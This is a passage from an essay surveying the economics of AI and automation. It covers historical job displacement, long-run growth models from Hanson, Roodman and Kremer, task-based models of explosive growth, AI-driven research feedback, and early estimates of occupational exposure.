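The formula is optimistic about employment because it assumes that the price falls in proportion to the labour needed. If labour is only half the cost of a product, halving the labour needed lowers the price by a quarter. Employment then rises only if *e* is above about 2.4, and if *e* is 1.5, employment falls by 23%. If the seller keeps part of the saving as profit, the price falls even less. For office work, the result depends on how much more software, legal advice or illustration people would buy at lower prices, which surely varies a lot between products.

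### Typographers and graphic designers

Design is a closer parallel to the creative work that AI now does. Specialist typographers used to prepare text for printing. Desktop publishing software let one person set the type and lay out the page, and Bessen reports that the number of typographers fell while the number of graphic designers rose. He gives no head counts for either group, so this is weaker evidence than the teller figures.

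Bessen also reports, however, that the median designer's pay stagnated for 30 years, while the top 10% of designers taught themselves and earned six-figure salaries. The internet and then smartphones created demand for designers who could work on screens, but most design schools still taught print. Bessen blames training that could not keep up with changing tools. Another possibility is that cheap software made ordinary layout work easy, so more people could compete for it. Under either explanation, an occupation can grow while pay rises very little for most of its workers.

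### The horse as a counter-example

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief suggested that human workers could lose their role, as farm horses did when tractors arrived. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee point out in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015) that the number of horses and mules in the United States had grown sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to 21 million, as railways spread. Trains took over long-distance transport, but wagons still had to bring goods to the station, so more trains meant more work for horses. Then cars, lorries and tractors took over the short journeys and the ploughing, and by 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules were left.

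Gregory Clark observes in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that horses could still have kept working at some wage, but that wage was too low to pay for their feed.

Machines had taken over part of the work of bank tellers by 1995 and of horses by 1880, which made the rest of their work more valuable. Whether workers resemble the tellers of 1995 or the horses of 1920 depends on whether customers still need something that a person can do and a machine can't do more cheaply. High demand helps workers only while that is true. If a machine does 98% of the work, a fifty-fold rise in sales keeps everyone employed, but if it does all of the work, higher sales create no jobs.

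Unlike horses, people can learn other occupations, own shares in the companies that make the machines, and vote for taxes and pensions. But owning shares and voting protect people's income, not their jobs, and learning a new occupation helps only if some occupations still need people.

### Whether new technologies spread faster than old ones

The most systematic evidence on how long countries take to adopt technologies comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It estimates that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and that the lag was shorter for newer technologies. The American cases above seem to fit this pattern.

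| Technology | Starting point | About half adopted | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in factories | First factory use, 1883 | 1919 | 36 |
| Automatic telephone switching (AT&T) | Invention, 1889 | Late 1930s | Almost 50 |
| Personal computers at work | IBM PC, 1981 | 1993 | 12 |

The last row uses Quartz's figure that almost half of US workers used a computer keyboard by 1993. That spread looks less impressive if counted from the first business computers of the early 1950s, which makes the lag about 40 years. Comin and Hobijn's trend has a related weakness. Their data end in the early 2000s, so they could show a 60-year lag for a technology invented in 1850 but not for one invented in 1980. This may explain some of the apparent acceleration, though probably not all of it.

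Their lag also measures how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, not how intensively people use it afterwards. In later work with Martí Mestieri, Comin found that the gap in arrival times between rich and poor countries had narrowed while the gap in intensity of use had widened. Similarly, American factories had motors within a few years of their invention but needed about four decades to rebuild around them. AI can arrive very quickly because it reaches people through computers and phones they already own. Firms still have to redesign their work around it, and there is much less evidence that this step has become faster.

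## What the long-run record of economic growth suggests

Steam, electricity and computers each took decades to raise output, and none raised annual growth by more than a couple of percentage points. People who expect 30% annual growth look to a much longer record for a precedent. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings must have taken millennia. Even between 1000 and 1500, world population, which then grew about as fast as output, rose by only about 60%. They argue that if growth has sped up this much before, it could do so again, and that AI is the most likely cause.

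The economist Robin Hanson and David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, have both quantified this argument. Hanson models long-run growth as a few abrupt changes of pace, and Roodman models it as one smooth acceleration.

### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes economic growth over the past two million years as a series of three modes. Within a mode, output doubles at regular intervals until a much faster mode takes over. Hanson fitted the model to estimates of world output that the economist Brad DeLong had built largely from population figures.

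| Mode | When it became dominant | Time to double output |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 2 million BC | 224,000 years |
| Farming | About 4900 BC | 909 years |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years |
| Hanson's possible next mode | Unknown | 1.3–2.3 weeks |

Farming shortened the economy's doubling time by a factor of about 250, and industry shortened it by a factor of about 150. Hanson also counted an earlier step, from the growth of animal brains (one doubling every 34 million years) to foraging. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years by each of these three factors gives the doubling times of one to two weeks in the last row. In Hanson's illustration, if people first notice a transition in 2041, the economy grows more by 2047 than it had in the previous two million years.

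That forecast rests on a tiny sample of two changes in world output and one in brain size. It also depends on the version of the model. Hanson's simpler version, which adds four modes together, puts the next doubling time anywhere from two and a half weeks to four years. The date of the next transition is even less certain, with different assumptions putting it anywhere between 1976 and 2120. In a later version, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

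Growth in the industrial mode has not matched the table either. World output has never doubled in 6.3 years, which Hanson attributed to a slow transition that would reach its midpoint in 2020. His formula gives world growth of 5–6% a year at that midpoint, but the world grew by about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019.

### More people, more ideas

Hanson offered only a tentative reason why growth should speed up. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave the best-known one, which combines two older ideas. The first is that any number of farmers can copy a plough's design, though only one can use the plough itself at a time. A population twice as large has about twice as many potential inventors, and everyone can use what they invent. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that better technology in poor farming societies lets more people survive but does not make them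 richer for long.

If technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people, and population rises to the number that technology can feed, then the population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size. A world of 200 million people should have twice the percentage growth rate of a world of 100 million.

Kremer found that this roughly held from prehistory until about 1950. He also compared societies that had no contact with one another and found that those that started with more people later had faster technical change and population growth. Ashraf and Galor's findings support the Malthusian part of the explanation. Between the years 1 and 1500, regions with better technology and richer land had denser populations, but not significantly higher living standards.

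The idea that population set the pace of invention is harder to test. DeLong (2026), in *Why the Agrarian Age Stayed Poor*, guesses that technology improved by less than 3% per century before the year 200 and by 8% per century between 800 and 1600, compared with 2% a year today. A shortage of inventors could explain the slow start, but so could a rival explanation DeLong lists, that rulers had no interest in inventions without an immediate political use.

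### The curve that reaches infinity

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) applies the same idea to output instead of population. The basic equation is

dY/dt = aY^(1+b),

where Y is world output and a and b are constants. Dividing by Y gives the growth rate, aY^b. If b is 0, the growth rate is constant, which is ordinary exponential growth. If b is 1, growth is proportional to size, as in Kremer's theory. For any b above 0, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. Using estimates of output from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman found b to be about 0.55, so an economy ten times as large grows about 3.5 times as fast.

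Such a curve reaches infinity at a definite date. With b at 0.55, each doubling takes 68% as long as the one before. The last one took 19 years, so the next would take 13, then 9, then 6. The infinitely many doublings to come would take only about 40 years in total, so output would become infinite around 2060. Under exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time, so output never becomes infinite.

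Roodman's full model adds random shocks, such as plagues and wars, and gives a median date of 2047 for output to explode, plus or minus 16 years. The date is earlier than 2060 because growth in recent decades has been slower than the fitted curve. The model puts the chance that output never explodes at about 1 in 10^69, but that figure assumes the equation is true, an assumption Roodman does not make.

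In a well-known precedent from 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and announced, evidently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, so the projection soon became inaccurate.

Roodman takes infinity as a sign that the equation eventually stops applying, because it leaves out things that matter at very high growth rates. Inventions take time to spread, production uses up energy and natural resources, and people change their behaviour when circumstances change. When Roodman added natural resources to a simulated economy, the economy took off, exhausted them and collapsed. Roodman therefore reads the result as an indication of general direction. If the long-run pattern continues, there will be another economic explosion, most plausibly through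 AI, but the same instability could also produce a crash.

### Why the loop broke, and what AI could change

Kremer's loop depends on extra output leading to more people, which stopped happening in the twentieth century. Women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in 2015–2020, although the world had become far richer. One common explanation is that technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each. When Roodman fits the model to population alone, the median date of the explosion moves from 2047 to 2175.

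AI workers might restore the feedback loop in which more output pays for more researchers, who produce more ideas and so more output. A rich country can't turn this year's income into more scientists next year, because children take more than 20 years to grow up and train. But a company that can run an AI researcher on a computer can add more by buying more computers. One comment on the essay *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* makes the same point, that population growth no longer limits the economy if AI systems can copy themselves.

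This argument works only if AI can do nearly all of the work in the loop, including building the computers. Formal growth models are needed to show what happens if AI can do only part of that work. Someone could reject every estimate of output before 1800 and still accept the argument that AI systems doing research would speed up growth.

### Why steady growth can't last forever

Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On*, on the blog Cold Takes, challenges the common view that 2% annual growth is normal and that anything much faster is an extraordinary claim. After 8,200 years of growth at 2% a year, the economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could leave it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

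Some readers objected that people could keep making life better without using more material, since better music, for example, needs no more atoms than bad music. Karnofsky defends the original claim in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, and it is hard to see how one atom's share of any experience could be worth more than everything the world now produces.

So growth must eventually change, but the calculation doesn't show when or in which direction. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* uses a similar calculation by Hanson to argue that growth must fall towards zero. The arithmetic is equally consistent with a slowdown that begins in the year 5000 and an explosion in 2040. Karnofsky's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks steady growth is a law of nature, but it is almost no help in predicting growth over the next twenty years.

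### How good are the ancient figures?

Roodman's series starts with world output of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC. That is a guessed population of 4 million multiplied by $400 per person, the economist Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) reviewed six population datasets and called the method behind all of them "educated guess-work".

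In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000–400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed with much of Garfinkel's case but accepted that the early data are very noisy and that a 1.5-fold error in the population for the year 1 would matter a great deal.

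One wrong guess about early population can remove the whole acceleration in population growth between farming's early days and 1500. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's figures for Kremer's series put world population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, growth rises from 0.037% a year before the year 1 to 0.061% a year after it. If there were really 255 million people in the year 1, growth instead slows from 0.042% to 0.034%.

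To test the effect of errors in the data, Roodman divided each figure by a factor that ranged from about 2.7 for the oldest to almost 1 for the newest, then multiplied by the same factors instead. The median date moved only to 2050 and 2043, respectively. This suggests that a general bias would matter little, but it doesn't test the more worrying case, in which the figure for a single date is wrong and those around it are right. The method also gives absurd results for some series. When Roodman applied it to output per person, the typical simulated history exploded before 6600 BC.

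### One acceleration or a few jumps

Growth rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution. Garfinkel's main argument is that this could have been a one-off change rather than the latest stage of a long acceleration. An exponent b of 0 would mean constant growth, and Garfinkel's estimates of b for population before 1700 range from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the data can't rule out constant growth.

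There are also reasons to think farming and industrial economies worked differently. Before industrialisation, people got nearly all their energy from plants and animals, news travelled at the speed of a horse or a sailing ship, and organised research hardly existed.

Christiano replied that if many separate things matter, someone has to explain why they all changed at once. If they changed at different times, growth would speed up gradually, as Roodman's curve implies. Garfinkel pointed to historians' accounts of chain reactions. In Robert Allen's account, for example, trade raised English wages, and the combination of high wages and cheap coal made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines. Christiano also argued that a model with three separate modes has more parameters, so it should fit better, but it fits the period after 1500 badly. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting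 centuries need not look like a clean switch, and that new crops from the Americas had boosted population unusually.

Roodman's own test favours Garfinkel. When the model is fitted only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 is higher than in about 95% of its simulated paths. Output after 1990 falls near the bottom of the simulated range. In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Roodman accepted that growth may come in episodes and gave significant weight to the possibility that they are all in the past.

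Another jump in growth is possible even if past growth came in separate jumps, as Garfinkel argues. *A note on historical economic growth*, by Karnofsky, points out that Hanson's model consists entirely of jumps and still leads to extremely fast growth within about a century. But if Garfinkel is right, there is no curve to extrapolate, and so no reason to expect the change around 2047 instead of 2200. Christiano's conclusion from the historical record was "maybe, maybe not".

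### Two centuries of steady growth

US output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, and the trend changed little as railways, electricity, antibiotics and computers arrived. Anyone who expects AI to change the trend has to explain why its effect would differ from that of these earlier technologies.

Roodman replies that economists don't have a good explanation for why growth has been so steady. The standard model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, assumes that technology improves at a constant rate and doesn't explain why. Some economists attribute steady growth to a growing population, but US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while income per person kept rising at much the same pace. Roodman thinks the past two centuries could be a pause in a longer acceleration. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy likewise finds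 no good economic reason to rule out transformative AI this century.

World output doubled about 15 times between 10,000 BC and 2019, and more than six of those doublings came after 1820. Counted in doublings, the 200-year pause spans over 40% of the growth in the 12,000-year record, so it deserves more weight than its length in years suggests.

Some recent work implies that even a constant growth rate is too optimistic a forecast. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that total factor productivity rises by about the same amount each year instead of the same percentage. If productivity is 100 and rises by 1 a year, growth is 1% now and 0.5% a century later. An earlier paper, *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023), finds that the yearly amount increased only around 1650, 1830 and 1930. The last two dates fall near the time when steam and factory electricity began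 to raise measured productivity. This supports Garfinkel's view that growth has had a few jumps, and it is compatible with AI causing the next one. But US income per person stayed close to its usual trend through the increases around 1830 and 1930, so another of the same size would fall far short of explosive growth.

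## Growth models in which AI does most of the work

Economists use growth models to work out how much of the world's work machines would have to do before growth sped up. Most of these models treat the whole economy the way labour economists treat a job, as a bundle of tasks. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) restates the standard version, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. People can do every task in it. Machines can do a share *b* of the tasks, so firms give those tasks to machines and the rest to people. Total output is

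Y = [*b*M^ρ + (1 − *b*)H^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where M is the quantity of each automated task, H is the quantity of each human task, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. A law firm that drafts a hundred times as many contracts still needs someone to negotiate each one, so σ is low for those two tasks. A shop can replace newspaper advertisements with online ones, so there σ is high.

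### What happens when machines do half the tasks

Suppose machines do half the tasks, people do the other half, and M, H and output all start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula simplifies to Y = 1/(0.5/M + 0.5/H). If machines then produce ten times as much, output rises to 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8. As M grows without limit, the first term shrinks towards zero and output approaches 2. With an elasticity of 1, output is the square root of M × H, so a tenfold increase in M raises output to about 3.2, and there is no ceiling.

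| Elasticity | Output with ten times the machine output | Output with unlimited machine output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 3.2 | No ceiling |

The ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity, which nobody knows precisely. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labour in the United States. Over that range, the ceiling in this example rises from 1.8 to about 100. The elasticity between tasks may also differ from the one between capital and labour.

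The example keeps the same number of people on each human task, but if machines take over half of the tasks people used to do, the displaced workers can move to the other half. Each remaining task then gets twice as many workers, and with an elasticity of 0.5 the ceiling rises from 2 to 4. Erdil and Besiroglu count this effect, which is partly why their numbers are so large. In their version, output rises up to a hundredfold when machines take over 90% of tasks, and a factor of ten of that comes from workers moving. They add that this assumes unlimited machine input. If AI put only nine times as much work into each task as before, output could rise at most about tenfold.

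The same model can explain why two centuries of automation did not make growth explode. With an elasticity of 0.5 and plenty of machines, automating 1% of the remaining human tasks each year raises output by about 2% a year, because people concentrate on fewer tasks. Growth stays steady as long as the percentage of remaining tasks automated each year stays the same.

### Machines that build machines

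If machines can do every task, the size of the workforce no longer limits growth. A company can buy twice as many machines in a few years, but a country can't double its workforce that quickly, and each extra machine adds less output when the number of workers stays the same. Once no task needs people, doubling the machines roughly doubles output, and the extra output pays for more machines.

Suppose that in a year each machine produces half its own value, the economy spends 30% of its output on new machines, and 5% of machines wear out. The stock of machines grows by 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 10% a year, without any new inventions. If better designs let each machine produce its full value in a year, growth rises to 25%. Trammell and Korinek conclude that output grows at an accelerating rate as long as the machines keep improving.

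Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that, if the economy saves 20% of its output, the computing for each AI worker would have to cost about $15,000 or less for this process to reach growth of 30% a year. They estimated that it cost about that much in 2023, if running an AI as capable as a person takes 10^15 calculations a second, a common guess for the human brain. If it takes ten times as many, they considered explosive growth unlikely at 2023 prices, though computing has been getting cheaper quickly. Their calculation leaves out the cost of robots, which AI would need for physical work.

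Better ideas strengthen the loop. Across the US economy, doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by only about 25%, because ideas get harder to find. Even so, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would keep accelerating if doubling all machines and AI workers raised output by more than about 60%. Economists usually assume that doubling every input doubles output, so growth could keep accelerating even if shortages of land or other resources made the gain considerably smaller.

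Davidson reached a similar conclusion in a 2021 report. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30% if AI becomes sufficiently advanced. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves give about even odds that widespread automation will happen and lead to explosive growth, so they must think explosive growth is at least as likely as not if the automation happens. Karger and colleagues report this estimate as if it were conditional on AI being able to replace most labour, which makes it sound less optimistic than it is.

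Epoch AI, a research group that Erdil and Besiroglu worked for, later built *GATE* (2025), an interactive model in which users can choose values for many of these quantities. Investment pays for chips and better algorithms, which together determine the supply of "effective compute". Using more of it to train AI lets AI do a larger share of tasks, while using more to run AI increases the number of digital workers on each task. The extra output finances more investment, but expanding quickly costs more. Users can assume either that all displaced workers move to the remaining tasks or that they all stop working.

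Some of GATE's simplifications make AI spread faster in the model than it probably would in reality. A benevolent planner chooses all investment and, in the basic version, knows exactly how AI will develop. GATE also ignores shortages of training data. Other simplifications, such as leaving out all technical progress unrelated to AI, lower the growth it projects. GATE is more useful for finding out which assumptions matter than for predicting when AI will automate work.

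### Weak links

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti accept most of this theory but expect growth to speed up very slowly. They call the tasks that people still have to do "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. A computer today is about 100 million times as powerful as the best ones of the early 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times more productive, as Jones points out in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

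Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks make up a share *s* of the economy's costs, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ)). Software is about 2% of US output, so infinitely productive software would make the economy about 2% larger if the elasticity σ is 0.5. If cognitive work is a third of output, infinite productivity at all of it would raise output by 18% with an elasticity of 0.3 and by 50% with an elasticity of 0.5. With an elasticity of 0.75, output would more than triple. These gains would be larger if displaced office workers took up other work, as in the example above.

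Jones and Tonetti also estimate that US private businesses would have lost at least 87% of their TFP growth since 1950 if no further tasks had passed from people to machines, even with existing machines still improving. To measure automation, they asked ChatGPT to list tasks and judge which ones machines did in each year, which is a shaky basis for such a precise figure. Their main estimate is that machines' productivity on a task rises at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's, but that lead falls to 0.1 points if automation was half as fast as ChatGPT judged.

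Jones and Tonetti then simulate two futures. If AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years, growth rises only to about 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

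Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously economists take these bottlenecks. Many optimists accept that bottlenecks exist but expect AI to clear them sooner. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) responds to a version of the model whose fastest scenario reaches 13% growth by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by then.

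Bottlenecks can also make the last stage of automation more dramatic. When the elasticity is low, the final human tasks hold back everything else, so automating them releases a great deal of output at once. Erdil and Besiroglu show that if machines take over the same number of tasks every year, growth is slow for decades and then extremely fast. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives a model in which low elasticity eventually leads to complete automation, because machines improve at the next task in line about as fast as at the tasks they already do, though this could still take a very long time. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, agrees that growth can accelerate, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

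The two sides mainly disagree about how long it will be before AI can do the last 10% or so of tasks. Average measures of AI progress are weak evidence on this, because the last tasks may be much harder than the rest. In office work, these tasks might include persuading a client, taking legal responsibility for a decision or noticing that a request makes no sense.

### When AI does AI research

AI companies report that AI speeds up their own research. If AI systems could do nearly all of this research, they could improve their own software so that the same chips could run more or better AI researchers. This could happen long before AI does most other work.

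Economists often write the growth rate of AI software efficiency, A, as proportional to R^λ/A^β, where R is the amount of research. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas get to find as A rises. When AI does the research on a fixed number of chips, R is proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

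Suppose the last doubling of software efficiency took a year. If λ is 0.6 and β is 1.8, the next doubling takes more than two years. If β is 0.5 instead, it takes about 11 months, and the pace has doubled after ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement in efficiency. So a result just above the threshold would produce a gradual acceleration. The largest early jump could come from having more researchers. Trammell and Korinek calculate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if the software were as efficient as the brain. That is about as many as there are people doing research worldwide, and the capacity has been doubling every ten months.

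The ratio λ/β is about one-third for the US economy as a whole, far below the threshold of 1. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates above 1 for software and about 5 for computer chips. The chip estimate is probably too high because it assumes that chip designers gained nothing from progress in other industries. All of these figures come from periods when people did the research. The ratio might be higher if AI does it, for instance because a company can copy its best AI researcher but not its best human one.

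There are also reasons to expect a lower ratio. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises a standard model because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of computing. A million copies of a mediocre researcher, like a million students, may not match one exceptional researcher. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises standard models for assuming that doubling the number of researchers always speeds progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. In practice, some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The essay still forecasts that automated research will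 produce a technological explosion, but probably a later one.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments and data for training, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes. These inputs don't grow automatically when software improves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore defines "self-sustaining acceleration" as faster progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. This is a much stronger condition than AI helping its developers work faster.

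*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the research loop with the economic one, in which higher output funds more research. In its simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years when AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors. Bottlenecks don't change this result as long as AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. The simulation extrapolates recent trends in AI progress, so the result depends on those trends continuing and on the loops being strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

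Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil have argued instead that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work across the economy, not from research. Trammell and Korinek's review supports part of this argument. Automating all production greatly raises growth in nearly every model they examine, while automating research alone may not. For example, with λ/β at one-third and the population growing by 1% a year, automating research raises long-run productivity growth only from 0.33% to 0.5% a year. Researchers may also need information that only businesses generate, such as how a new material wears in use.

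Someone can accept all of this and still expect research to matter most for timing, because a few years of faster research could bring forward the AI systems that do the ordinary work, even if the research loop then slowed down. The two views also imply different early signs. If the research loop is strong, the speed-up will appear in AI capabilities first. On Barnett and Erdil's view, AI revenue and output should grow as AI takes on more kinds of ordinary work.

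### Wages on the way to full automation

In the task model, wages do not decline steadily as automation spreads. Suppose an economy has 100 workers and 300 machines, a machine can do as much of an automatable task as a worker, and the elasticity is 0.5. The table shows what happens as machines become able to do more tasks, with the number of machines fixed.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Total output | Wage |
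|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 171 | 1.65 |
| 50% | 300 | 2.25 |
| 75% | 400 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 400 | 1.00 |

Early automation more than doubles the wage, because cheap machine work makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Once more than 50% of tasks are automated, the wage falls as workers compete for the few tasks left. From 75%, the 300 machines are too few for all the automatable work, so firms use people for it too, and a worker earns only what a machine would earn. The wage is therefore back at its starting level while a quarter of tasks still need people and output is at its peak.

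The point at which workers start to compete directly with machines depends on how many machines there are. With 900 machines, this would happen only when machines could do 90% of tasks. Rapid automation therefore threatens wages most if companies can't build machines fast enough to keep up.

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh fitted a similar model to economic data. In their baseline, automation is complete after 20 years and output growth reaches 18% a year. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), wages in that scenario rise slightly and then collapse before full automation. Trammell and Korinek consider the early rise robust but warn that the later fall depends on the model's details. Economists can't observe the productivity of workers and machines separately, and other values that fit the same data give a different final wage.

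In nearly all of these models, labour's share of income approaches zero after full automation, but wages can still be good if the economy is large enough. If AI does the same work as people but is better at some tasks than others, wages rise for the same reason that two countries with different skills gain from trade. But if robots become profitable enough, companies may stop buying the equipment that makes human workers productive, and wages can fall.

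Edhan and Hellman (2026) report in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* that the economist Pascual Restrepo also finds that labour's share approaches zero as computing power grows. Restrepo defines bottleneck work, roughly, as tasks that must either expand without limit or become ever more valuable as the economy grows. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) applies this definition to physical work. People would keep working however much computing power there was if even one essential physical task were impossible to automate. If the task could be automated but took a great deal of computing power, they would keep working as long as computing power was limited.

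In Edhan and Hellman's own model, a job is a set of tasks, and it stays with a person as long as at least one of those tasks needs a human. As AI takes over more tasks, fewer jobs need a person, so total labour income can fall even if pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. Average pay would then be a poor guide to how workers as a whole are doing.

### Land, energy and regulation

Models of self-replicating machines leave out inputs whose supply is fixed. Trammell and Korinek add land and natural resources, which they assume earn 5% of income. Growth can then no longer accelerate without limit, but it can still be very fast. If TFP grows by 1% a year and capital earns a third of income, output per person grows by about 1.5% a year. With the same TFP growth, if machines do all the work, capital and AI earn 95% of income and output grows by 20% a year.

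These limits would eventually constrain growth, but perhaps not soon. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that people have built on only about 1.5% of the world's habitable land, and that sunlight could supply around a thousand times as much energy as people now use. Even without any gain in efficiency, that would leave room for the economy to grow about a hundredfold. The need to build enough factories and power stations could limit growth sooner. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) expects physical capital to become the next bottleneck after human thinking. China's economy has grown by about 10% a year for long periods and by about 15% at its peak. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that growth of 30% a year would take only a doubling of that peak rate, with AI helping to do the building, but the whole world would have to manage it, not just one country.

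Governments could also slow AI down, for example by limiting large training runs or requiring human supervision in hospitals and courts. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because countries would have to cooperate for decades while giving up enormous gains. They point out that Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out. This is weak evidence about AI, because Britain was trying to keep the machines from its rivals while using them at home. A rule that only a licensed lawyer may sign a contract restricts use at home, and professions can defend such rules without any international agreement. But keeping growth near 2% would take many such rules across most of the economy.

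Erdil and Besiroglu think most of the objections are unlikely to succeed on their own. The objections matter more in combination, although several depend on the same low elasticity and so would probably succeed or fail together.

### Looking for an acceleration in the data

The economist William Nordhaus proposed checking the data for signs that these models predict before a take-off, such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income for capital. In 2021 he concluded that a take-off was not near. The evidence is still mixed. Jones and Tonetti put capital's share of income in US private business at 35% in 1950, 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023. But output has not grown any faster, and capital's share can rise for reasons unrelated to automation, such as higher profits for dominant companies.

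The lack of a visible effect so far is weak evidence about whether one will come later, as it was with steam before 1830. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, growth follows almost the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or never do 3% of them.

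## Estimates built from lists of tasks

In the growth models, the outcome depends heavily on the share of tasks that machines can do. To estimate that share, most researchers start from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. The early 2023 edition lists 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks, such as operating a ventilator (nurses) and cashing cheques (casino cashiers). Researchers rate each task for what a machine could do, average the ratings within each occupation, and weight the occupations by how many people work in them or how much they earn. The resulting measure, called exposure, shows how much work a technology could affect but not when.

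### The 47% figure

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University published the most famous early estimate in 2013. They rated whole occupations instead of tasks. With machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model on these labels and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated, based on how much the work required qualities that machines seemed to lack, such as dexterity, originality and persuasiveness. Occupations with a probability above 70% employed 47% of US workers.

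Frey and Osborne wrote only that these occupations could be automated over an unspecified period, perhaps a decade or two, and they did not estimate how many jobs would be lost. Many people nevertheless took their finding to mean that almost half of all jobs would disappear within twenty years. A score of 90% meant that an occupation closely resembled those the researchers had marked as automatable, not that the job had a 90% chance of disappearing.

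Rating whole occupations also made the total larger, because it overlooked harder-to-automate tasks that only some workers in an occupation do. A bookkeeper, for instance, may also spend part of the week dealing with customers. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked instead at the tasks that individual workers reported doing and found that only 9% of US jobs were highly automatable.

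Similar estimates of other threats to jobs have a poor record. Anthropic's economists mention a well-known attempt to measure how many US jobs could move abroad, which classed about a quarter as vulnerable. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs was still growing healthily.

Frey and Osborne also found that low-paid jobs were most at risk of automation, and they put the risk for software developers at about 4%. Ten years later, researchers who rated tasks by their exposure to language models found that better-paid jobs were more exposed, as were jobs that use programming and writing skills.

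### The 2023 exposure scores

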